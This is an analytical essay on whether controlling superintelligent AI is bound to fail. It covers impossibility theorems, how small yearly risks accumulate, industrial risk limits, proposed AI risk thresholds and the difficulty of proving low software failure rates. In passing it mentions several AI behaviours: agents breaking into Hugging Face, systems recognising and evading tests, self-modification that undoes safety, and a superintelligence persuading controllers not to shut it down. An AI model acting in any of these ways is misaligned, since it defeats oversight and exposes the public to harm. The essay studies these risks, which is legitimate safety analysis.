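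Yampolskiy's argument uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In the theorem, a checker for arbitrary programs has to be right about every program, whereas an arbitrary AI in the argument is one built without much thought for safety. Such a system may well be unsafe, but it isn't necessarily one of the programs that a given checker can't decide about.

The 91 percent figure also isn't the probability that the system will be unsafe, since specialists can build unsafe systems and other people can build safe ones.

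Whether safe designs are a tiny minority depends on how we describe the set of possible designs. Valmari's variant of C++ shows that a minority of an infinite set can become a large majority under a different description. Even if everyone agreed on how to count, the proportion of unsafe designs wouldn't be the probability of failure, because developers don't choose designs at random. Almost every way of arranging the parts of an aircraft would leave it unable to fly, but most of the aircraft that engineers build do fly.

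Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, says "we would be toast" if our task were to control a highly intelligent machine that somebody had handed to us. He thinks we have a better chance because we can design the machine. But he says the same objection applies to methods that guarantee we won't understand the result, such as copying a human brain electronically or evolving programs in a simulation.

This suggests a better version of Yampolskiy's argument. Aircraft designers understand why their designs fly, but MIRI stresses that AI developers can't tell from a system's good behaviour in training which goals it has. If developers select systems for good test results, their choice might therefore be almost random with respect to safety. They would be choosing among the designs that training tends to produce and that pass the tests, not among all possible designs.

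We can illustrate this version with invented numbers. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 systems that training produces are unsafe, and that the tests catch 99 percent of these and pass every safe one. Then 100 safe systems and nine unsafe ones pass, so about 8 percent of the systems that pass are unsafe. If the tests catch only half of the unsafe systems, 450 pass, and the share rises to about 82 percent. If only 100 of every 1,000 systems were unsafe, and the tests still caught half of them, about 5 percent of the systems that pass would be unsafe.

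The result depends almost entirely on how often training goes wrong and how good the tests are. Yampolskiy could be right that training goes wrong very often and that the tests are very poor. A superintelligence might be very good at recognising tests, so they would catch few failures in the systems where failure matters most. But these claims need evidence about training and testing.

### What the theorems leave open

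The theorems are compatible with any probability of control failure, from 0 to 1, for a particular AI system. They don't rule out a low probability, because the system may be one that somebody can prove safe within a model, but they are no reason to expect one.

The impossibility results don't show that a guarantee of control is impossible for a particular design. There are still good reasons to doubt that anyone could guarantee control in the real world under all circumstances. People may define harm wrongly, hardware may fail, and the proof may rely on false assumptions about the world. We can't guarantee that a bridge will never fail for the same reasons, and they would apply even if Turing had found a way to check every program perfectly.

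The theorems show that nobody will ever invent a checker that gives the right answer about every program. Anyone who expected companies to build whatever they liked and then put it through a universal safety test needs another plan. But the theorems give no reason to change the estimated probability of failure if developers were already expected to choose a design that people could prove things about.

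Alfonseca and colleagues give an example of how people come to trust programs without such a test. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. People are confident that it won't because they have opened apps every day without this happening and know roughly what phones can do. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory can't settle the question.

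Neither the theorems nor Yampolskiy's two arguments show that failure is likely. But an argument from "no guarantee" to "control will fail" could rest on a much smaller probability of failure, as long as people keep taking the risk for long enough.

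## Whether a small risk of failure grows to near certainty over time

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Fridman asked Yampolskiy how likely it was that superintelligence would destroy civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy answered that controlling it would be like building "a perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He said people might do a good job with the next few models, but the models will keep learning, meet hostile people and eventually modify themselves. Control would therefore, in his view, require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs on the first try and stay that way "for a hundred years or more".

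The strongest argument for moving from "control is not guaranteed" to "control will fail" is that a small risk grows to near certainty if it is repeated often enough. A man who drives home drunk once will probably get there, but if he does it every night for forty years he will probably crash.

The comparison with perpetual motion is less apt than it sounds. Friction always takes some energy from a spinning wheel, but we know of no law that makes a machine a little less safe every year. Control also doesn't require bug-free software, since ordinary programs have many bugs and most of them do very little harm.

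Yampolskiy had made the claim about security in general eight years earlier. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) proposes a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which holds that every security system will eventually fail. The paper supports the theorem with examples rather than a proof. People have picked locks, forged signatures, emptied bank vaults and escaped from supermax prisons, and the paper claims that every attempt at security in human history has eventually failed.

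Thieves can pick locks, but many bicycle locks rust away without anyone having tried to pick them. When millions of copies of a safeguard are in use, some will fail even if each is very reliable, so past failures are weaker evidence about any single safeguard.

The paper also lists AI failures from 1959 to 2016 and predicts that they will become more frequent and more serious as AI becomes more capable. The entries include a fatal self-driving car accident and a game lost by a champion-level Go program. People were using far more AI in 2016 than in 1959, so the growing number of listed failures doesn't show that individual systems failed more often.

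### How the chances multiply

The failure rate is the probability of a control failure in one period, given none so far. If we call the rates in successive years p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, the chance of getting through T years without a failure is

(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − p<sub>T</sub>)

The result depends heavily on what happens to the rate, as these invented cases show.

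| Failure rate | No failure in 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% in the first year, then halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3, and so on | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| Unknown, with even odds that it is always 0 or always 1% | 68% | 50% | 50% |

Yampolskiy's argument depends on a constant rate of failure. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, used a constant rate to argue that nuclear war was virtually inevitable. In *Nuclear War*, he imagines someone playing Russian roulette once a day with a 600-chambered revolver. The player has about a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month and can expect to live a hundred times as long as someone using a six-chambered revolver, but will almost certainly die from the game eventually if it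 continues indefinitely.

If a yearly risk of 1 percent halves every year, the chance of at least one failure never exceeds 2 percent, because it can't be greater than the sum of the yearly risks. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) sets out disarmament campaigners' argument that the odds must eventually turn against us, because even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. They are right that the risk would never reach zero, but that doesn't make war inevitable.

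When every rate is below 1, the chance of never failing stays above zero if and only if the rates have a finite sum. In the third row of the table, for example, the rates fall towards zero but their sum grows without limit, so failure is certain in the end. However, knowing that a system will eventually fail is not much use without some idea of when. In this case, the chance of failure would take close to 10<sup>30</sup> years to reach 50 percent, and the universe is only about 14 billion years old.

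Failure can still be likely when the risks add up to a finite sum. A million risks of one in a million, for example, add up to 1, which leaves a 37 percent chance that nothing goes wrong.

### When nobody knows the rate

The last row of the table is for someone who thinks control is equally likely to be completely secure or to have a 1 percent chance of failing each year. Their estimate of the chance of survival falls towards 50 percent over time but never below it, because no risk accumulates if control is secure.

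If the annual risk of failure is equally likely to be zero or 1 percent, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 50 percent. Averaging the two rates first, to 0.5 percent a year, would wrongly put that chance below 1 percent. Each year without a failure is some evidence that the rate is zero. After 100 such years, the chance that it is zero has risen from 50 to 73 percent, even though nobody has made the system safer.

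Over 10,000 years, a failure rate of one in a million a year would give almost the same result as a rate of exactly zero, which a critic may reasonably say no real system has. It is harder to decide how much weight to put on the low rate, and a short record doesn't help much. Hellman later compared the first 66 years of nuclear deterrence to 66 coin tosses that all came up tails, which makes the chance of heads hard to estimate. Even if the risk of war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of going 66 years without one would have been about 50 percent.

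### Many systems at once

If 100 systems each have an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 10 percent in the first year and 63 percent over ten years. To keep the yearly risk from growing as the number of systems rose, developers would have to make each system safer. If the number of systems doubled every year and developers halved each system's failure rate every year, the yearly risk would stay about the same.

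But failures may not be independent. Suppose all 100 systems are copies of one model, and the same event would trigger a hidden fault in all of them. They then fail together or not at all, so the yearly risk stays at about 0.1 percent, but a failure involves 100 systems instead of one. Yampolskiy thinks several AIs are harder to make safe than one. That is true if every one of them has to be safe, but less clear if, as LeCun hopes, the safe ones can stop the others.

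### What would make the rate fall or rise

In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". An article in The Strategist objects that repeated coin flips are a poor model of human conflict, because one year's events can change the next year's odds. War was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962. The article also quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and people cut it by a fifth every year, the total risk over all time is only 5 percent.

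Garwin's sum shows what steady progress would achieve, but not that the progress will happen. With AI, the failure rate might fall because researchers find better methods, developers settle on a fixed design, or people learn from small failures. It could also rise if systems become more capable, if they modify themselves and undo whatever made the earlier version safe, or if more developers start building them, some carelessly.

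A system can go a long time without failing even as its risk of failure rises. If the annual risk starts at one in 100,000 and doubles every ten years, the chance of no failure in the first century is 87 percent. The chance of getting through the next fifty years as well is less than 1 percent.

People can also bring the failure rate to zero by switching the system off, which by definition they can still do as long as control hasn't failed. If they used a superintelligence with a constant failure rate of 0.1 percent a year for ten years and then stopped, it would have about a 1 percent chance of escaping control. Yampolskiy could fairly object that people would not give up something so useful.

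Self-modification is difficult because every change is a new chance to go wrong. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a "gate" that accepts or rejects each change could keep the sum of the risks finite while letting an AI improve forever. One kind of gate is a classifier, which sorts changes by whether they look safe. Since some unsafe changes look like safe ones, a classifier that lets fewer unsafe changes through must also reject more safe ones. Scrivens proves that if the risk of accepting an unsafe change falls quickly enough, the classifier eventually stops accepting improvements. The proof doesn't cover some slower declines in risk that also keep the sum finite.

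The other kind of gate accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. Scrivens's version calculates how far the AI's settings can move before its behaviour could cross a safety boundary, and accepts only smaller moves. In a worked example with a million safe changes and the same limit on total risk for both gates, the best classifier accepts about 87 and the proving gate about 500,000. Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a small, old language model, where it accepted about 35 percent of the safe changes. The claim that it accepted no unsafe ones relied partly on estimates. The method also still needs somebody to specify where the safety boundary is.

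If developers specify it badly, the gate may work as designed while the system gets worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that an AI's measured score can rise with every accepted change while its true score falls. Developers could then think they were on Garwin's path when the failure rate was rising.

The same arithmetic applies to a permanent ban. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that somebody will break the ban and build superintelligence, the ban has only a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. And if every security system eventually fails, so will the one that enforces the ban. Yampolskiy could answer that a ban that lasts two centuries still gives people two centuries without superintelligence. That is a good answer, but it depends on comparing how quickly the two risks accumulate, which is a different argument from rejecting superintelligence because control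 would fail one day.

### What a proof of eventual failure would have to show

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on what a proof of impossibility would have to establish. It would have to show either that an AI can't modify itself many times with knowably stable goals and a "bounded low cumulative failure probability", or that nobody can tie those goals to what the programmers intended, with a similarly low cumulative probability of failure, while the AI's picture of the world keeps changing.

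A proof of the kind Yudkowsky describes would show much more than that there is no guarantee against failure. A design with a 2 percent chance of ever failing has no such guarantee, but its existence would refute the proof if people could know that the figure was right.

To keep the total risk at 1 percent over a billion self-modifications, the average risk of each would have to be about one in 100 billion. That seems hopeless if each modification carries a separate risk. But if one proof covers all of them, the doubt is about whether the proof and its assumptions are sound, and it doesn't grow with the number of modifications. If people are 95 percent confident that they are sound, the chance that no modification goes wrong is at least 95 percent, whether there are ten or a billion.

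*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that lasting certificates of this sort are available only for narrow systems. It proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a currently safe system will still be safe after its next self-modification. It also shows that any practical check that never rejects correct evidence will approve some sequence of changes that keeps violating the safety requirement.

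Like Turing's theorem, these results don't give a failure rate for any particular system. Some sequence of changes gets past the check, but an AI may be very unlikely to follow it. Developers could also use a proving gate like Scrivens's, though Gumbau Mezquita thinks this sacrifices generality. Yudkowsky's condition is still unmet, since nobody has shown that every useful design must have a high cumulative probability of failure.

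### Whether partial safety could make failure worse

If failure really were certain, safety measures might do harm. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is sure to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The friend shouldn't give it to her, because it would only help her climb higher before she falls.

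The version for AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present an argument that people should not make AI safer. Its objection to safety measures is that they work for a while, whereas Tam Hunt worries that safety research gives developers false confidence. Cappelen and colleagues treat the argument as a puzzle with a conclusion that is hard to believe, and ask which premise is wrong.

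An optimist rejects premise 1 because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. The reply is that safety measures depend on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety is far harder to achieve than damage, as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. If AI helps with safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may fluctuate, and a brief period in which the power to harm is greater could be enough for a disaster.

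The argument can hold even if failure isn't certain. Suppose AI without a safety measure would fail early and kill 10,000 people, while AI with the measure would kill a million if it failed. If we count only those deaths, the measure is worth having only if it gives AI more than a 99 percent chance of never failing. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider four ways humanity might survive. Two of them involve a plateau in AI progress, like the climber reaching a ledge.

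Other people accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. This challenges premise 2. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures such as developing an antiviral drug, and they agree that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, because the climber could grab one as she fell. But they doubt any net would be good enough for very powerful AI.

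The objection they find hardest to dismiss is that the first failure may not be the last. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much bigger, but we should obviously still save it. They reply that, with AI, we can't be sure the later disasters will happen anyway. An early disaster might also make people more careful, and apparent safety might attract money that brings the final disaster sooner.

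So the argument depends on whether an early failure would stop AI development, as a fall from four feet puts the climber back on the ground. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and then carried on. Nobody died, so that was nothing like the failure Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, and a disaster that killed 10,000 people might well lead governments to stop AI development. If it didn't, withholding safety measures would only have added an early disaster to the later ones.

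A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI Safety* objected that the paper overlooks a halt, which is the measure Yudkowsky wants. Premise 3 does not hold for a halt that works, because such a halt keeps AI from becoming more powerful. It is like persuading the climber to come down while she is only four feet up.

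## How much risk safety-critical industries accept

The risks of plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns add up with every flight and every year a reactor runs. Regulators know this but still allow flights and reactors, as long as the risk stays below a limit. These limits are a good test of Hunt and Yampolskiy's claim that "probabilistic confidence" isn't enough when the stakes are high.

The aircraft limit in the table below comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises manufacturers on how to meet its rules. The launch limits come from *Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set the American reactor goals. Risktec, a consultancy, lists the yearly limits that hazardous industries generally use, which grew out of work by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE).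 *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects the reactor benchmarks and the levels of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (US) | Each type of failure that could kill several people | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
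| Nuclear power (US goals) | Prompt death of an average person nearby in a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
| | Death from cancer caused by the plant, for people nearby | 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes |
| Nuclear power (US benchmarks) | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Hazardous industry | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 per year |
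| | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| | Death of either, at a "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million per year |
| Transport of dangerous substances (UK) | Accident killing 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels (Switzerland) | Accident killing 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |
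| IEC 61508, levels 1 to 4 | Dangerous failure of a safety system in constant use | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million per hour |
| | Failure of a rarely used safety system when needed | From 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Space launch (US) | Casualties among the public as a whole | 0.0001 expected per launch |
| | Any one member of the public becoming a casualty | 1 in 1 million per launch |
| | Any one worker at a neighbouring operation becoming a casualty | 1 in 100,000 per launch |

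None of these limits is zero, but they are hard to compare at a glance because some are per hour and others per year. At its strictest level, IEC 61508 allows a safety system up to a one in 100 million chance of failing dangerously each hour, or about one in 11,000 over a year of constant use.

A failed safety system doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, either. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises too high once every ten years, and a relief valve fails to open one time in 100, the most that level 2 allows. The tank would then be in danger about once every 1,000 years.

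### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA sorts failures by severity, and each step up in severity cuts the permitted probability by a factor of 100. A failure that gives the crew slightly more work may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours. One that could kill two or more people must be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to happen to any plane of that type while the type is in service. The FAA uses once in a billion flight hours as a guide to what "extremely improbable" means.

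In the 1960s, British regulators put the chance of a severe aircraft accident at about one in a million per flight hour, and estimated that faults in an aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of such accidents. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours. Adding up every possible hazard to check this would have been impractical, so they assumed that a plane's systems could fail catastrophically in no more than 100 ways and gave each an equal share of the risk, which was one in a billion per flight hour.

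The FAA's well-known safety target is based on the accident record at the time it was set, a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. The FAA has kept it because planes designed to meet it have turned out to be acceptably safe.

The limit still allows accidents. Suppose that 1,000 planes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure exactly at the limit, with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour, has about a 9 percent chance of happening in that time. If the type had 100 such possible failures, we would expect nine of them to happen. The FAA says that the figure is neither a goal nor a forecast for the accident rate, and that meeting it isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

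Manufacturers must also show that no single failure would cause a catastrophe. If losing one bolt would crash the plane, they generally can't justify the design by arguing that the bolt is very unlikely to fail. This rule is closer to Yampolskiy's reasoning than the one-in-a-billion standard is, because a low probability of failure isn't enough. But a manufacturer can comply by adding a second bolt and checking that a fire or a bird strike wouldn't break both. A similar rule for AI would require that no single safeguard's failure could let a system escape control.

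In a few cases, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of using probabilities. It does this for certain cabin safety equipment, because so many things affect an evacuation that nobody can calculate the chance that the equipment will fail when people need it. Regulators therefore use both the specific facts about parts that Dean Ball described and the failure rates that Max Tegmark described.

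### Comparing new risks with old ones

The American nuclear goals explicitly limit a plant's risk relative to the risk from other accidents. If one person in 2,000 died in an accident each year, a nuclear plant could add at most one in two million to the yearly risk of prompt death for an average person nearby. According to NRC (1998), the Commission told its staff in 1990 to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough". The goals are a policy, not a regulation, but they have influenced the regulations.

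The benchmarks for core damage and large releases express these goals as events that engineers can analyse, though Zamalloa-Chion notes that they still depend on American risk figures from the 1980s. They also help clarify the disagreement over meltdowns in the case for a halt. Tegmark's figure of one in 10,000 years matches the American benchmark for core damage, though he was wrong to call it a legal requirement. Russell's figure of one in ten million is at least a hundred times stricter than every core-damage benchmark Zamalloa-Chion lists, but it matches the Russian and French benchmarks for a large release.

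A benchmark that is reassuring for one reactor may be less so for a whole industry. If 100 reactors each had exactly a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, the chance of at least one accident would be about 1 percent a year, or 33 percent over 40 years. Society can withstand an occasional accident of that kind, especially if the containment building holds.

The nuclear goals are also averages over a year. NRC staff pointed out that the risk can be much higher for short periods, such as during certain shutdown operations, and suggested that a separate goal might be appropriate then. A yearly limit on AI risk could have the same weakness if most of the danger came in the few weeks after a company first ran a new model.

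According to Risktec, Britain's HSE also set its limit by comparison, choosing one in 1,000 a year for workers because people in high-risk groups already faced roughly that risk. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly choose limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied other industries. Shipping regulators are an exception, but they still took their ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefit.

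Many regulators treat one in a million a year as a low risk for one person, possibly because they copied the figure. They agree much less about large accidents. The British and Swiss limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, though the limits cover different activities. According to an explanation published by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, British regulators don't apply the nuclear limits everywhere because people accept some risks more readily than others. People will have to choose a limit for AI, because no calculation produces the right one.

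### The duty to do better than the limit

A factory that meets the British limits may still have to become safer. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe three regions of risk in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A company may run a risk in the middle region only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where major accidents could happen, traces the three regions to a 1992 document about nuclear power stations.

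"Reasonably practicable" means a company has to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a factory exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a one in 50,000 chance of death each year, which is well under the public limit. A new valve would halve that risk for 20 years, preventing 0.2 deaths on average. If the valve costs £20,000, the company would be paying £100,000 for each death prevented and should install it. If the valve costs £200 million, the figure would be £1 billion, and the company can reasonably refuse.

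Koessler and colleagues report complaints that ALARP is vague, makes people harmfully cautious and stifles innovation. The argument for it is that it gives a company a reason to keep improving safety after meeting the limit.

The duty would be very demanding if regulators applied it to extinction. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would prevent 8,000 deaths on average, counting only people alive today. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, that reduction would be worth £16 billion, even before allowing for the word "grossly". Anyone who wants to build superintelligence and manage its risk as engineers do would therefore have to spend enormous sums on safety, even if the risk was already tiny. They might also have to accept long delays, depending on what people would lose by waiting.

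### Who is exposed, and how many die together

Risk limits are looser for workers than for the public. In hazardous industries the limit for workers is ten times higher, and the American launch rules use the same factor for the individual risk to workers at neighbouring operations. A worker at a chemical plant is paid to be there, has some training, and can look for another job, while a family living across the road may get nothing from the plant.

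By that reasoning, nearly everyone would count as the public when it comes to superintelligence. An engineer at an AI company has chosen to take part and may own shares worth millions, but a farmer who has never used a computer would face the same risk of extinction without having agreed to it. She might later benefit from new medicines, but a family living across the road from a drug factory might also benefit from its medicines, and they still count as the public.

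Limits also tend to be stricter when more people could die at once. The American building standards that Zamalloa-Chion tabulates allow an ordinary home about a one in 33,000 chance per year of a gradual failure that doesn't spread. For a sudden failure that spreads through the building, the limit is about one in 1.4 million for a home and one in ten million for a hospital.

Expected casualties are an average, so they can hide the risk of a disaster. A launch with a one in ten million chance of causing 1,000 casualties has an expected 0.0001 casualties, the same as a launch with a one in 10,000 chance of causing one. The eCFR therefore includes a separate rule on "high consequence" events. Operators can meet it with a system that ends the flight if the rocket goes off course. Alternatively, they can show that any failure they could reasonably foresee would cause no more than 0.001 expected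 casualties if it happened, or that the rocket has proved reliable enough. A superintelligence, unlike a rocket, might be able to talk its controllers out of shutting it down.

### A 10 percent chance that everyone dies

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next ten years. Spread evenly, that gives each person about a 1 percent chance of being killed each year. This is roughly 100 times the usual annual limit of one in 10,000 for a member of the public, ten times the limit for workers, and 10,000 times the level that regulators call broadly acceptable.

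About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent. An extra 1 percentage point would more than double the average person's chance of dying in a given year. At the severe-accident risk that British regulators estimated for aviation in the 1960s, a person who flew day and night for ten years would have about an 8 percent chance of being killed, assuming every severe accident killed everyone on board.

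To meet the limit for the public, developers would have to cut each person's ten-year risk from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. Ball's off-the-cuff figure of 0.01 percent, if spread over ten years, would be one in 100,000 a year. That is well below the limit but still in the middle region, where developers would have to keep reducing the risk.

The comparison is imperfect, mostly because it is too lenient on AI. The public limit covers one person's risk, regardless of how many others die at the same time. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the British transport limit is also one in 10,000 a year. Extinction would kill eight million times as many. A limit reduced in proportion would be about one in 80 billion a year, 800 times stricter than the ceiling Russell proposed. Nobody designed the transport limit for eight billion deaths, so this figure shouldn't be taken too seriously, but it does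 show that one in 10,000 is a generous limit for extinction.

Ordinary limits also depend on people being around after an accident to tighten the rules. The FAA could keep its figure from the 1960s because it could check that figure against decades of flights, including the ones that crashed. Nobody would be left to correct a limit on extinction risk after an extinction.

Finally, these limits assume that some authority can refuse permission, but no agency can close every AI laboratory in the world. Somebody would also have to divide the permitted risk among the developers. If five companies each took a one in 10,000 risk of killing everyone, the total would be about five times the limit. American launch regulators dealt with a similar problem. According to Koessler and colleagues, they used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast separately, at 30 in a million each, and then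 replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

People might reasonably accept more risk from AI than from a chemical plant, because AI's benefits could be much greater. The 10 percent figure could also be much too high, since it is someone's judgement, whereas engineers calculate the risk from a reactor by studying its parts. But the figure could be too low as well, and a regulator who thought a factory might be 100 times over the limit would be unlikely to let it open before there was a better estimate.

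Safety engineers don't follow the rule that anything short of certainty is unacceptable. Regulators require a lower probability of failure when the harm would be greater, but the FAA accepts a probability above zero even for the worst failures. Hunt and Yampolskiy could reply that they apply the rule only to existential risks, which aircraft manufacturers don't face. But someone who wants the limit to be exactly zero for extinction needs to explain why an extremely low limit, such as Russell's, wouldn't be enough.

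Society accepts imperfect safety in planes and reactors, but regulators would forbid either at a risk anywhere near 10 percent, and some of the people building AI put its risk at least that high. The comparison therefore gives little support to people who want to build superintelligence. Zamalloa-Chion complains that many people are too comfortable with chances of extinction far above what the rules allow for a single death, but also worries that a strict numerical limit would only encourage companies to produce clever arguments for tiny numbers. That danger is real, and whether anyone could honestly demonstrate such a low risk for advanced AI is a separate problem.

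### Limits written for AI

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, considered how AI companies might use limits of this kind. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits how likely and severe a harm may be, from a capability threshold, which is a model ability that triggers stronger safeguards. When they wrote in June 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, but no company appeared to have said how much risk it would accept.

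If a company uses only capability thresholds, nobody knows how much risk they allow. The company might set a strict threshold for cyberattacks and a lax one for loss of control without noticing, because the two have no common unit. Risk thresholds can all use the same unit, such as expected deaths. But testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer is much easier than estimating the chance that it will do so and cause a disaster.

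Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds. Suppose the risk limit is one in a million a year, and experts think a model that can copy itself would create a risk of one in 100,000 without new safeguards. The company would set a capability threshold at self-copying and require safeguards that cut the risk at least tenfold. In practice, it would then rely mostly on testing for that capability. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues say the estimates should inform decisions but not settle them. They leave the limit itself open and think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set it.

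Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see its own risk estimate and then call it acceptable, but the company may be tempted to lower the estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or require companies to bring in outside assessors and give each only part of the problem. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much a model helps with acquiring the material and another how much it helps with releasing it. An assessor who sees only one part would find it harder to steer the final estimate.

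Companies might also argue about what to compare the risk with. AI adds to some existing risks, such as cyberattacks, and for these it makes sense to limit the increase. But if a company could leave out the risk its competitors would create anyway, each could use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. Koessler and colleagues treat rogue AI as a new risk, so this argument should be less tempting in that case, though a company could still claim that somebody else would have lost control of an AI if it hadn't.

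At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. Each company could base its thresholds on model capabilities, risk estimates or something else.

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it commit to estimating the probability and severity of each "systemic" risk from their most advanced models. They must define risk tiers by what a model can do, explain why staying within certain tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case their tests missed something or their safeguards fail. They may develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable.

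Before they put a model on the market, they must also send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold. They have to update it if they have good reason to think something has seriously undermined it, such as a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in could therefore oblige a company that has signed to reconsider whether its own model is safe enough.

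The *Code of Practice* sets no numerical limit. Companies may express their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and they choose their own criteria for what is acceptable. Words can work if everyone agrees on what they mean. The FAA uses words too, but a manufacturer can't decide for itself what "extremely improbable" means. Two AI companies could both call a risk acceptable when one means a 1 in 100 chance and the other means 1 in 100 million.

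Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but the underlying duties are law. According to CSET's *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025), providers must ensure that a model is safe and secure if they used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it, a level that several well-known models had passed by July 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model.

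## Whether a very low failure probability could be shown for advanced AI

A limit of one in a billion per hour is useful only if someone can show that a system meets it. The obvious way to show this is to run the system for a long time and count the failures.

If a system has probability p of failing in each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure support, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate of at most about 3/n. After 300 such trials, the rate is probably no higher than one in 100. To support a rate of one in a billion per hour, we would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

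Engineers reach such small numbers for hardware by multiplying the failure probabilities of backup parts. If a hundred pumps each run for about four months, they total 300,000 hours, and if none fails, the failure rate is probably below one in 100,000 per hour. If a plane carries two pumps and needs only one, the chance that both fail in the same hour is then below one in 10 billion. This works only if the pumps fail independently, so engineers give them separate power supplies and keep them apart.

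### Why the multiplication fails for software

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) why engineers can't do the same with software. Its faults are there from the start rather than caused by wear, and each leads to a failure when an input triggers it. A backup copy has the same faults, so it fails at the same moment as the original.

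Engineers can instead ask separate teams to write different versions of the software and use the majority output. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions run once a second, and each has a one in a million chance of failing on each run. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail on the same run within an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent.

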